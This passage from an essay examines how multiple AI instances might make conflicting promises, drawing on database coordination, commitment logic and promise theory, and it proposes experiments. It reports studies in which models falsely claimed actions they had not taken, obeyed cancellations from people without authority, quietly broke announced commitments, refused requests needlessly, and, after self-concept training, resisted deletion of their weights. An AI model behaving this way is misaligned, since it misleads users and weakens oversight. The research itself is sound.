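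A central register is more practical, although it doesn't always preserve the order in which instances sent their requests. Lamport describes a process that sends a request to a central scheduler and then messages a second process. The second process sends its own request after getting the message, but that request reaches the scheduler first. The shop can accept this and rank requests by order of arrival, much as a land register does, but each instance must wait for the register's reply before it promises anything.

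### When instances can promise without checking

Ideally, instances would not have to wait for one another. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out exactly when copies of a database can avoid this wait. Each copy decides whether to accept a change by looking only at its own contents, and the copies merge their contents later. The database's designers specify a rule that the data must always obey, such as that no two employees have the same ID number.

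Bailis and colleagues prove that the copies can answer every request, end up with the same data and never break the rule, all without consulting one another, if and only if merging valid states that developed from a common starting point always gives a valid state. If every merge is valid, each copy only needs to check its own changes. If some merge is invalid, the connection between two copies could fail just before they reach the states that produce it. Each copy would have only valid data and so no grounds for refusing the change, and the rule would be broken once they merged. For example, one copy could give Stan the number 5 while another gives it to Mary. Neither copy's list breaks the rule, but the merged list assigns the same number to two people.

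VIOLIN fails this test in the same way. The rule is that at most one customer may be promised the violin. Both instances start with no promises, then one moves to {Alice} and the other to {Bilal}. Each state obeys the rule, but the merged state {Alice, Bilal} breaks it. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because a double promise remains possible as long as both instances may promise the violin without checking.

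FRIDAY HOURS also fails the test, even though any two of the bookings fit, because the test compares whole states and a state can contain several bookings. One valid state has two bookings totaling 8 hours, and another has one booking of 4 hours. Merging them gives 12 hours of bookings when only 10 are available.

Some changes pass the test, such as recording that Alice has released the shop from its promise. An instance can do this without checking with anyone, because removing a promise can't create a double one. Bailis and colleagues also distinguish assigning a particular ID number from assigning any unused one. The second is safe if each copy has its own range of numbers. Similarly, if the shop had ten identical violins, it could assign five to each of two instances, and each could promise "one of our student violins" from its own five. An instance could safely promise the violin in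 the window only if that violin was in its share.

### Locks and holds

The simplest way to check is with a *lock*. An instance takes sole control of the violin's entry in the register, checks that the violin isn't promised to anyone else, writes in Alice's name and releases the lock, while other instances wait. If each use of the lock takes *d* seconds, the shop can make at most 1/*d* promises a second about that item.

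*d* increases with the distance between machines. Bailis and colleagues calculate that machines in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change need about 83 milliseconds for each, which limits them to 12 changes a second. With machines in eight places from Ireland to Sydney, the limit is about two a second. That would be a serious problem for someone selling stadium tickets, but not for a shop selling one violin. The shop would have more trouble if an instance kept the lock for a whole conversation. If Alice took five minutes to decide, *d* would be 300 seconds, and Bilal would get no answer until she had finished.

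If the register is unreachable, an instance that promises anyway risks the same conflict as in VIOLIN, while one that refuses may lose a sale for no reason. For a single violin, I think refusing is clearly better, since the instance can offer to contact the customer later if it has a way to do so.

A provisional hold deals better with slow customers. The instance asks the register to hold the violin for Alice until 10:10, and the register rejects other requests until then. If Alice confirms in time, the hold becomes a sale, and otherwise it lapses. Until she confirms, the instance should promise her only that nobody else can buy the violin before 10:10. Bilal's instance can tell him when to come back. The hold mostly disadvantages Bilal, who may give up and buy a worse violin elsewhere while Alice is only browsing. A shorter hold is better for him but gives Alice less time to think.

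Holds become more complicated when one promise depends on several records. A repair might need both the technician's time and a part from another company. In *two-phase commit*, a coordinator first requests a hold from each system, then confirms the arrangement only if every hold succeeds. If the coordinator fails between the two steps, the technician's hours may stay on hold for a repair that is never confirmed.

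Messages can also cross in transit. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, describe a merchant who cancels an offer while the customer's payment is on its way. The customer now expects a book, but the merchant's records show no obligation to send one. Chopra and Singh had earlier proposed deciding in advance which party's action takes priority. Their newer method makes a cancellation end the whole transaction, so that a late message can't revive part of it. The shop has the same problem if Alice confirms a second before 10:10 and her message arrives a second after. It should tell her beforehand whether the sending time or the arrival time counts.

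### Quotas

Instances can avoid most of this waiting if the firm divides its stock in advance. Bailis and colleagues describe the escrow method, which O'Neil published in 1986. A bank might divide a balance of $100 among five servers, so that each can pay out $20 without asking the others. The balance can't fall below zero, because no server can spend another's share.

In FRIDAY HOURS, the firm could give each of the three instances 3 hours and keep 1 in reserve. The shares add up to 10, so the instances can't promise more than the technician has. But every customer wants 4 hours, and no instance can promise 4 on its own. It has to get the extra hour from the reserve or from another instance:

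| Step | Left for instance 1 | Left for instance 2 | Left for instance 3 | Reserve | Promised so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Instance 1 takes the reserve and promises 4 hours | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Instance 2 takes an hour from instance 3 and promises 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Instance 3 offers its last 2 hours, and the customer accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

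The third customer still gets less than 4 hours, but learns this before relying on a promise of 4. If instances couldn't exchange hours, only the first customer could get a full repair, and 6 hours might go unused.

Quotas of 4, 4 and 2 would have suited these customers better, since two instances could then have promised 4 hours without sending any messages. So quotas work best when a firm can predict what people will ask for. They also leave hours idle if most customers reach the same instance. With hundreds of conversations at once, each conversation's quota would be only a minute or two of the technician's time, so a firm would do better to give quotas to a few servers that each handle many conversations. The firm would also have to reclaim unused hours when a server failed.

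A violin can't be divided, so one instance would have a quota of 1 and the rest would have 0. This would prevent a double promise, but customers who reach an instance with a quota of 0 would have to wait while it requests the quota.

### What a record of a commitment contains

A register needs a standard form for its entries. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, describes a commitment to act with the same four parts as Wei and colleagues' notation for promises by AI assistants. Chopra and Singh write it as C(x, y, r, u), with the *debtor* x first, then the *creditor* y, the condition r and the result u. If the violin costs £900, the register in VIOLIN should contain:

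- C(shop, Alice, Alice pays £900, Alice receives the violin)
- C(shop, Bilal, Bilal pays £900, Bilal receives the violin)

Singh proposes that a debtor can't be committed to the same creditor, on the same condition, both to bring something about and to prevent it. The shop therefore can't be committed to Alice both to deliver the violin and not to deliver it, but the postulate allows the two entries above. This seems right if Owens is correct that both promises bind, because deleting Bilal's entry would hide something the shop owes. To prevent the conflict, the shop has to add its own rule that there is only one violin.

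For the same reason, the shop's commitments can conflict even if each customer agrees with the shop about what they are owed. Chopra and Singh call a creditor and debtor *misaligned* when the creditor expects something that the debtor doesn't recognise as a commitment. Alice and Bilal could each be aligned with the shop even though it has promised them both the same violin.

To use the notation, the shop must also decide who the debtor is. *Commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh) allows the debtor to be an organisation that contains several agents but acts as one party towards outsiders, which fits a shop with many instances. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) also gives a commitment a context group, which can settle disputes and release the debtor. If the shop sold through an online marketplace, for example, the marketplace could be the context group and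 decide the outcome for Alice and Bilal.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, repeat a standard principle of this field, that one agent can't directly commit another, so recording an agent as the debtor isn't enough to bind it. If a chatbot says "a colleague will call you back" but has no way to ask a colleague, they call the promise empty. If it does have a way, they count the promise as *anchored* only when the chatbot uses the right tool in the same turn, for instance by opening a ticket. By this standard, an instance that tells Alice it has reserved the violin should have made the reservation. But the tool must also check for other promises, or both instances could anchor theirs and still conflict.

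*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a record for each task that one agent delegates to another. The record starts as a request, which the second agent can accept or decline, and then tracks progress until there is evidence that the work is finished. An instance could use this to arrange a repair with the technician's scheduling agent before promising it to a customer.

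### Promise theory

Promise theory, which Mark Burgess introduced for managing networks of computers, also starts from the principle that agents can promise only their own behaviour. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2009) call two promises from one agent *incompatible* if the agent can't physically carry out both, even if they are made to different people. They also distinguish breaking a promise, which means contradicting it, from not keeping it. If this definition of breaking is extended to promises made to different people, as seems natural, the shop breaks its promise to Alice at 10:05, when it promises Bilal the same violin, whoever eventually gets it. In ordinary English the shop hasn't broken any promise yet, but the unusual definition reflects a real change, since the shop has already made itself less trustworthy.

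Bergstra, Bethke and Burgess (2007), in *A process algebra based framework for promise theory*, turn this into a rule for making promises. They call a task *exclusive* if an agent can't do it for two others at once. An agent may promise an exclusive task only if it hasn't already promised it to someone else. In their example, Jan offers Mark a lift to a university in Bremen, and Mark accepts. When Jürgen offers one too, Mark declines because he can't travel in two cars, and Jürgen withdraws his offer.

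In VIOLIN, the rule forbids the promise to Bilal, but only if the shop is the agent and a shared register records all its promises. If each instance is a separate agent, neither has promised anything twice, so the rule allows both promises.

It is less useful in FRIDAY HOURS. The technician's day isn't exclusive, because two customers can share it. Bergstra and colleagues also define incompatibility between pairs of tasks, but no pair of 4-hour bookings is incompatible. All three bookings would pass unless the firm also kept a running total. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, mentions agents that promise 10 parking spaces for 20 cars, and suggests that they can take turns. That may work for parking, but a customer promised 4 hours on Friday may not want to move 2 of them to Monday.

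### Why OWN CONDUCT is harder

No existing register is likely to contain the promise to Chen. A booking system records violins and hours, but probably not essays that an AI has promised not to help rebut. Bailis and colleagues warn that their method protects only the rules designers have written down, so a database could pass every check while one instance broke another's promise.

If the instance does record the promise, whether there is a conflict depends on what "I" covers. If it covers only Chen's conversation, merging the promises to Chen and Dana gives a valid state, and the instances didn't need to consult each other. If it covers the whole model, the merged state is invalid. To prevent this, every instance, including those working for other companies, would have to check a common register before agreeing to rebut an essay. Quotas wouldn't help, because a promise never to do something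 leaves no allowance to divide among instances.

Recording the promise also doesn't bind the other instances, because one agent can't commit another. Bergstra and colleagues allow an exception when the second agent has already promised to comply with the first. A developer could create a similar arrangement by training or instructing every instance to follow the entries in a register. The developer would then have to decide which promises an instance may enter, since otherwise any user could try to talk one instance into restricting all the others.

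The wording would also cause trouble. Burgess argues that agents running on the same model won't necessarily understand one another, because each interprets words in its own context. One instance might think that correcting Dana's grammar counts as helping with a rebuttal, and another might not. Dana might also paste in Chen's argument without his name. Burgess notes that a limited set of options, like a fast-food menu, makes such misunderstandings less likely. For example, an entry could specify the essay, the kinds of help ruled out, the scope (one conversation, one product or every use of the model) and an end date. Chen would need to see and accept this version, or he might still expect more than the register contains.

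A ban that every instance has from the start requires much less coordination. Bailis and colleagues show that copies can enforce a rule against one particular value without consulting each other, because each can check for that value on its own. If the developer had given every instance the same clear ban on rebutting Chen's essay before either conversation, Dana's instance could have refused her without checking a register. In OWN CONDUCT, however, one instance adopts the ban during a conversation, and the others don't have it. That instance can still safely promise Chen that it won't write a rebuttal in their conversation.

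## Experiments and a field trial on how AI agents handle commitments

A shared register helps only if instances record their promises in it, read it and act on it. Several recent experiments test how well AI agents do these things, though almost all study one agent at a time. No published experiment seems to have two instances of a model promise the same thing to two people. The closest real case is a marketplace at Anthropic, where four agents tried to sell each employee's belongings at the same time.

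### Promising without making the arrangement

Suppose an instance tells Alice that it has put the violin aside but never enters the reservation. The next instance to check the register will find the violin free and can promise it to Bilal. Tang and colleagues measured how often language models make this kind of mistake. They collected or wrote 293 requests for something to happen after the conversation ends, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. They gave these to four fairly small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in five set-ups. One set-up had no tools, one had only basic tools such as a clock, and the other three added, respectively, a scheduler, a memory and a way to pass requests to human staff.

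A response failed if it promised something the model couldn't do, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without using the tool for it. When they had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages, the four models failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more advanced OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%, mainly because it usually admitted what it couldn't do. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses in this study, including its own.

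The 45.9% is probably too high for a typical shop. The automatic checker sometimes mistook an honest refusal for an empty promise, and correcting for this could lower the figure to 31.5%. The failure rate also depended heavily on where the requests came from. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the requests the researchers wrote from templates, but on only 12.0% of those taken from customer support.

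Giving the models the right tool reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. Models with a scheduler still failed in 14.8% of responses, and models with a memory tool falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4% of responses.

Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies. Telling the models plainly what they could do between messages cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing the models to either use the scheduler or decline cut failures by 4.4 percentage points, but needless refusals, in which the models turned down requests they could have met, rose by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones cut failures by 12.5 points and raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points.

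Rewriting a reply to make it honest still leaves the violin unreserved. A shop could avoid the problem by having its booking software, rather than the instance, send reservation confirmations. The software would also need to check that the reservation is for the right violin, since the study counted any use of the right kind of tool as a success.

### Who can cancel a promise

If Alice changes her mind at 10:10, the shop should mark its promise to her as released, but not if it only has Bilal's word that she has lost interest. Wei and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction, using 1,440 scripted episodes in a simulated workplace chat. In each episode, a team member asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, and the script supplies the assistant's promise. Someone may then cancel the request: the person who made it, a colleague that person has named to decide,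 another colleague, a manager or a bot.

A model can err by dropping a promise because someone without authority told it to, or by carrying out a promise after the promisee has released it. The table gives the rates of both errors when the assistant had no policy on who may cancel. Strict accuracy counts a response as correct only if the assistant did the right thing and, where necessary, told the promisee.

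| Model | Dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled | Dropped a promise after a message from someone without authority | Carried out a promise after the promisee directly cancelled it | Strict accuracy with a policy | Strict accuracy with a policy and a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 35% | 40% |
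| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 81% | Not tested |

The second column includes hints and messages from bots, which some models were less likely to act on. When an ordinary colleague directly told the assistant to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. These two models kept track of the conversation but obeyed whoever had just spoken. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, would acknowledge the promisee's cancellation and then do the task anyway a few messages later. Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so most of its errors in the second column look like forgetting rather than obedience.

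Given a short policy on who may cancel a promise, the larger models mostly stopped obeying the wrong people, but the smaller ones still carried out cancelled promises. To stop doing so, they needed a record of whether each promise was still owed. A record that named only the promisee could make the problem worse. Gemma-4-12B carried out 74% of cancelled promises with such a record and 53% with none, presumably because the entry still described the promise as open.

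Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep a commitment ledger. With the ledger but no policy, Gemma-4-12B carried out only 4% of cancelled promises. But in 42% to 85% of runs, all five models recorded cancellations by people who had no authority to make them. Adding the policy reduced these false entries. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna reached a strict accuracy of 83%, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other models gained between 4 and 10 points, which could be due to chance.

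These false entries would do more harm in a ledger that many instances share. If Bilal says that Alice no longer wants the violin, and his instance records this as a release, every other instance will treat the violin as available. Without a policy, four of the six models checked such second-hand reports with the promisee in at most 10% of runs. The shop could design its ledger to accept a release only from Alice's own account or from a member of staff.

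The experiment used a single assistant whose promises the researchers had written in advance. It therefore shows how models treat a promise already in their own conversation, not whether they would make a second, conflicting promise.

### When breaking a promise pays

An instance may also have a reason to break a promise that it remembers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. In one game, players share a lake, and each publicly announces how many fish it will catch, then privately chooses a number. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In most of these cases, their written reasoning didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

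This is weak evidence about promises like the one to Alice. The researchers chose the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and the games had no penalty for ignoring an announcement. On Owens's account, a promisor communicates an intention to be bound, and these models never communicated one. A model might take a promise more seriously if it had made the promise itself, to a customer who then cancelled an order elsewhere.

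The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. On this view, a shop does nothing wrong if it sells a violin it had agreed to sell to Alice to a higher bidder and covers her loss. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises a 2025 study that he and Matthew Krzus carried out at Filevine, a legal software company. They asked five AI models whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other side, and they collected 158,388 answers.

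GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. All the models correctly worked out the price at which breaking it became profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference. The models were 8.9 percentage points more likely to recommend a breach if the contract fixed the damages in advance. Asking the model to act as the client's lawyer raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 but lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

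A shop that asks what to do about its double sale could therefore get different answers from different models. But newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, which were asked to advise someone else about a single contract. A model may be less willing to break its own commitments than to tell a client to break a contract and pay damages. The advice also doesn't help much when both customers have contracts, because the shop has to break one of them whether or not it agrees with Holmes.

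### Whether a model treats a copy as itself

In OWN CONDUCT, the promise to Chen restricts Dana's instance only if the "I" in the promise includes that instance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tests whether training can change what a model counts as itself. Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho trained versions of five open-weight models to identify with their weights, their instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short answers about what "I" refers to. The answers expressed no wishes or value judgments, so any change in the models' choices had to come from the idea of the self alone.

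The researchers then told each version that an identical copy was running elsewhere, and asked whether the copy was itself. Before training, the models said yes less than 1% of the time. After training, models that identified with their weights said yes in 70% of responses, compared with 80% for those that identified with their goal and 83% for those that identified with their preferences. Models that identified with their instance never said yes. Those that identified with their family said yes in 39% of responses, and in many of the rest they explained that both copies were parts of one larger self.

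The training also changed what the models tried to protect. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than before the training to reject a proposal to delete those weights. But because an identical copy would have the same weights, they approved of being shut down and replaced by one in 74% of cases, compared with 47% for the untrained models.

If Dana's instance resembled the untrained models and learned of the promise to Chen, it would probably see the promise as someone else's. A developer might be able to change that with fairly little training, so whether other instances honor the promise could depend on training that Chen knows nothing about. But the experiment didn't involve promises, and an instance that sees a copy as itself might still not keep the copy's word, just as people break resolutions they know they made.

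### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an AI agent then bargained for each of them in the company's Slack. The agents couldn't consult the people they represented. In the marketplace whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

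Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace at the same time, so each employee had four agents offering the same belongings independently. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Anthropic wanted to see whether better models got better deals, and they did. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did.

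The four versions produced 782 deals, 596 of them in the three versions that didn't count. At least two versions sold the same item in 161 cases. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in one version and $38 in another, so if both deals had counted, the buyer would have bought the same bike twice. Some of the 161 items probably went to different people in different versions, as in VIOLIN, but the company's write-up doesn't give the number.

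Nobody had to settle these conflicts, because only the deals in one version, Run A, were binding. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose Run A. If it drew the run at random after the bargaining, the method was a lottery. If it fixed the run beforehand, the arrangement was closer to an A-corp whose manager gives only one instance a token to sell. Either way, Anthropic adopted all the deals from one run, so it didn't have to settle each of the 161 items separately.

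The participants could watch Run A and one other run in Slack, but they didn't know which was real or that some agents used a weaker model. They saw the results of all four runs and ranked them in a survey before they learned that Run A was the real one. The write-up implies that they understood only one run would count. Their deals were therefore like Liberman's conditional promises. An employee who got a bargain in a run that didn't count could be disappointed but had no claim to it.

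Project Deal shows that copies of one seller's agent will readily sell the same things several times, and that a rule announced in advance can keep this from causing trouble. It doesn't show how people react when two unconditional promises conflict. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had $100 each from the company to spend, so a customer who was counting on a violin for Monday's audition might be much more upset than they were about losing a purchase.

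### Agents that negotiate or work at the same time

A firm may even find it profitable to let its agents make agreements that it can't keep. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer that needs one item by a deadline and sends out several AI negotiators at once, each to a different seller. This is VIOLIN in reverse, since the danger is that several sellers accept and the buyer wants only one. Suppose there are *m* negotiators and each seller accepts with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that two or more accept is

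1 − (1 − *q*)^*m* − *mq*(1 − *q*)^(*m* − 1).

In the main example, the buyer makes the most profit with 13 negotiators and a *q* of 0.161. At least one seller then accepts about 90% of the time, but the formula implies that two or more accept about 64% of the time, so the buyer would disappoint at least one seller in most of its purchases. This is still the most profitable choice because each surplus acceptance costs the buyer only 5% of a typical seller's minimum price. If that cost rises while *q* stays the same, the best number of negotiators falls or stays the same. Compensation for disappointed sellers would therefore make up for their losses and also give the buyer a reason to cause fewer of them.

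These figures come from mathematics and simulation, without any language models. Some of the acceptances might also be tentative, in which case turning a seller away would not break a promise.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models and had one seller's agent bargain with many buyers through private channels. Unlike the instances in VIOLIN, that agent could read all the conversations.

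An agent that has all the information may still use it badly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests single agents that serve several people at once. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when the users' instructions conflicted. An instance that finds both Alice's and Bilal's promises in a shared ledger could still handle them badly.

Engineers have also studied agents that interfere with one another's work. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that worked at the same time on a live computer cluster and left it in a state that they couldn't have produced by working one after the other. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives an invented example of an agent booking a flight for 14 June while someone is moving the trip to 21 June. It treats finding such failures in real deployments as an open research question, so nobody can say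 with much confidence how often cases like VIOLIN already occur in businesses.

### A direct test

A direct test could begin by finding out how often the conflict arises. Two instances of one model would each serve a customer of a shop with one violin, and both customers would ask to buy it. The researchers would let the instances write their own replies. Each pair of instances would work under one of four conditions:

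1. They see only a stock list with one violin on it.
2. Their instructions add that other instances are serving customers and that the stock list doesn't show promises.
3. They can also read and write a shared list of promises.
4. They must use a register that rejects a second reservation.

The main measure would be how often both customers receive an unconditional promise. The researchers should also count conditional promises, claims about reservations that don't exist, and refusals to sell a violin that is still free. Otherwise, a model that refused every customer would get a perfect score. With 400 pairs in each condition, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points. Even the fourth condition might not eliminate double promises, because an instance could promise the violin without trying to reserve it.

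The researchers would need to observe actual pairs, since multiplying averages could be misleading. Suppose half the pairs get shop instructions that lead every instance to promise the violin, and the other half get instructions that lead none to. Instances promise it half the time overall, so multiplying would give a quarter as the share of pairs in which both promise it, but the actual share is half. Repeated trials with the same instructions would still be useful, because *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that instances of one model tend to share beliefs but can reach different ones by reasoning differently.

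In the second part, a new instance would read the records of both promises, decide who gets the violin and write to both customers. The researchers would vary who came first, who needs the violin more and whose message appears last. In one version, Alice withdraws and a third customer, Carla, offers £200 more than Bilal agreed to pay. Philosophical views about promises say what the shop should do, so no result could prove one of them right. But each view implies a different pattern of decisions, which the researchers could compare with what the model does:

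| Rule the model might follow | Alice came first and needs are similar | Nobody knows who came first | Alice withdraws and Carla offers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Alice gets the violin and the shop owes Bilal nothing | No reason to prefer either | The shop may sell to Carla |
| Owens | Probably Alice, with an apology and amends to Bilal | Either, with an apology and amends to the other | Bilal gets it |
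| Reinach | Coming first gives Alice no advantage | No reason to prefer either | Bilal gets it |
| Holmes | Whichever sale is more profitable after damages | The same | Carla gets it if her extra £200 exceeds Bilal's damages |
| Obey the latest message | Whoever wrote last | Whoever wrote last | Carla gets it if she wrote last |

The version with Carla best distinguishes Hobbes from Owens, because both would probably give Alice the violin if she still wanted it. The model's messages would also provide evidence, such as whether it tells Bilal that the shop broke a promise or that he never really had one. In NO ORDER, the researchers could also check whether the model invents a reason to think one customer came first.

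FRIDAY HOURS would test whether instances add up the bookings in a ledger. The third instance would see two 4-hour bookings and a request for 4 more hours, and should offer the remaining 2 hours or suggest another day.

A separate experiment could test whom the model treats as bound by a promise. Dana's instance would read that someone had promised Chen never to help anyone rebut the essay. In different versions, the promise would come from another instance of the same model, a different company's model working for the same deployer, or one of the deployer's human employees. In the last two versions, the promise would be made in the deployer's name. If the model treats a promise as binding only the instance that made it, Dana's instance should help her in every version. If it treats the promise as binding the whole model, it should refuse only in the first. If it treats the promise as binding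 the deployer, it should refuse in the last two, and also in the first if the other instance was speaking for the deployer.

This experiment needs a comparison in which Chen asked for such a promise but nobody made one. Without it, a refusal might show only consideration for Chen. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with the trained models from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. If the models that identify with their weights refuse Dana more often, but only when the same model made the promise, then their idea of themselves probably explains the difference.

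Only a study with human participants would show what disappointed people think they are owed. The researchers could recruit people who want a modest item, let two instances promise the same one to two different people, and offer the person who loses out an apology, cash or a close substitute, chosen at random. If Riedener and Schwind are right about the point of a promise, people who wanted the item for its usual purpose should be more satisfied with a substitute than with cash of the same value. Participants would have to agree beforehand that the study might mislead them, and the researchers should give everyone the item or its full value at the end.
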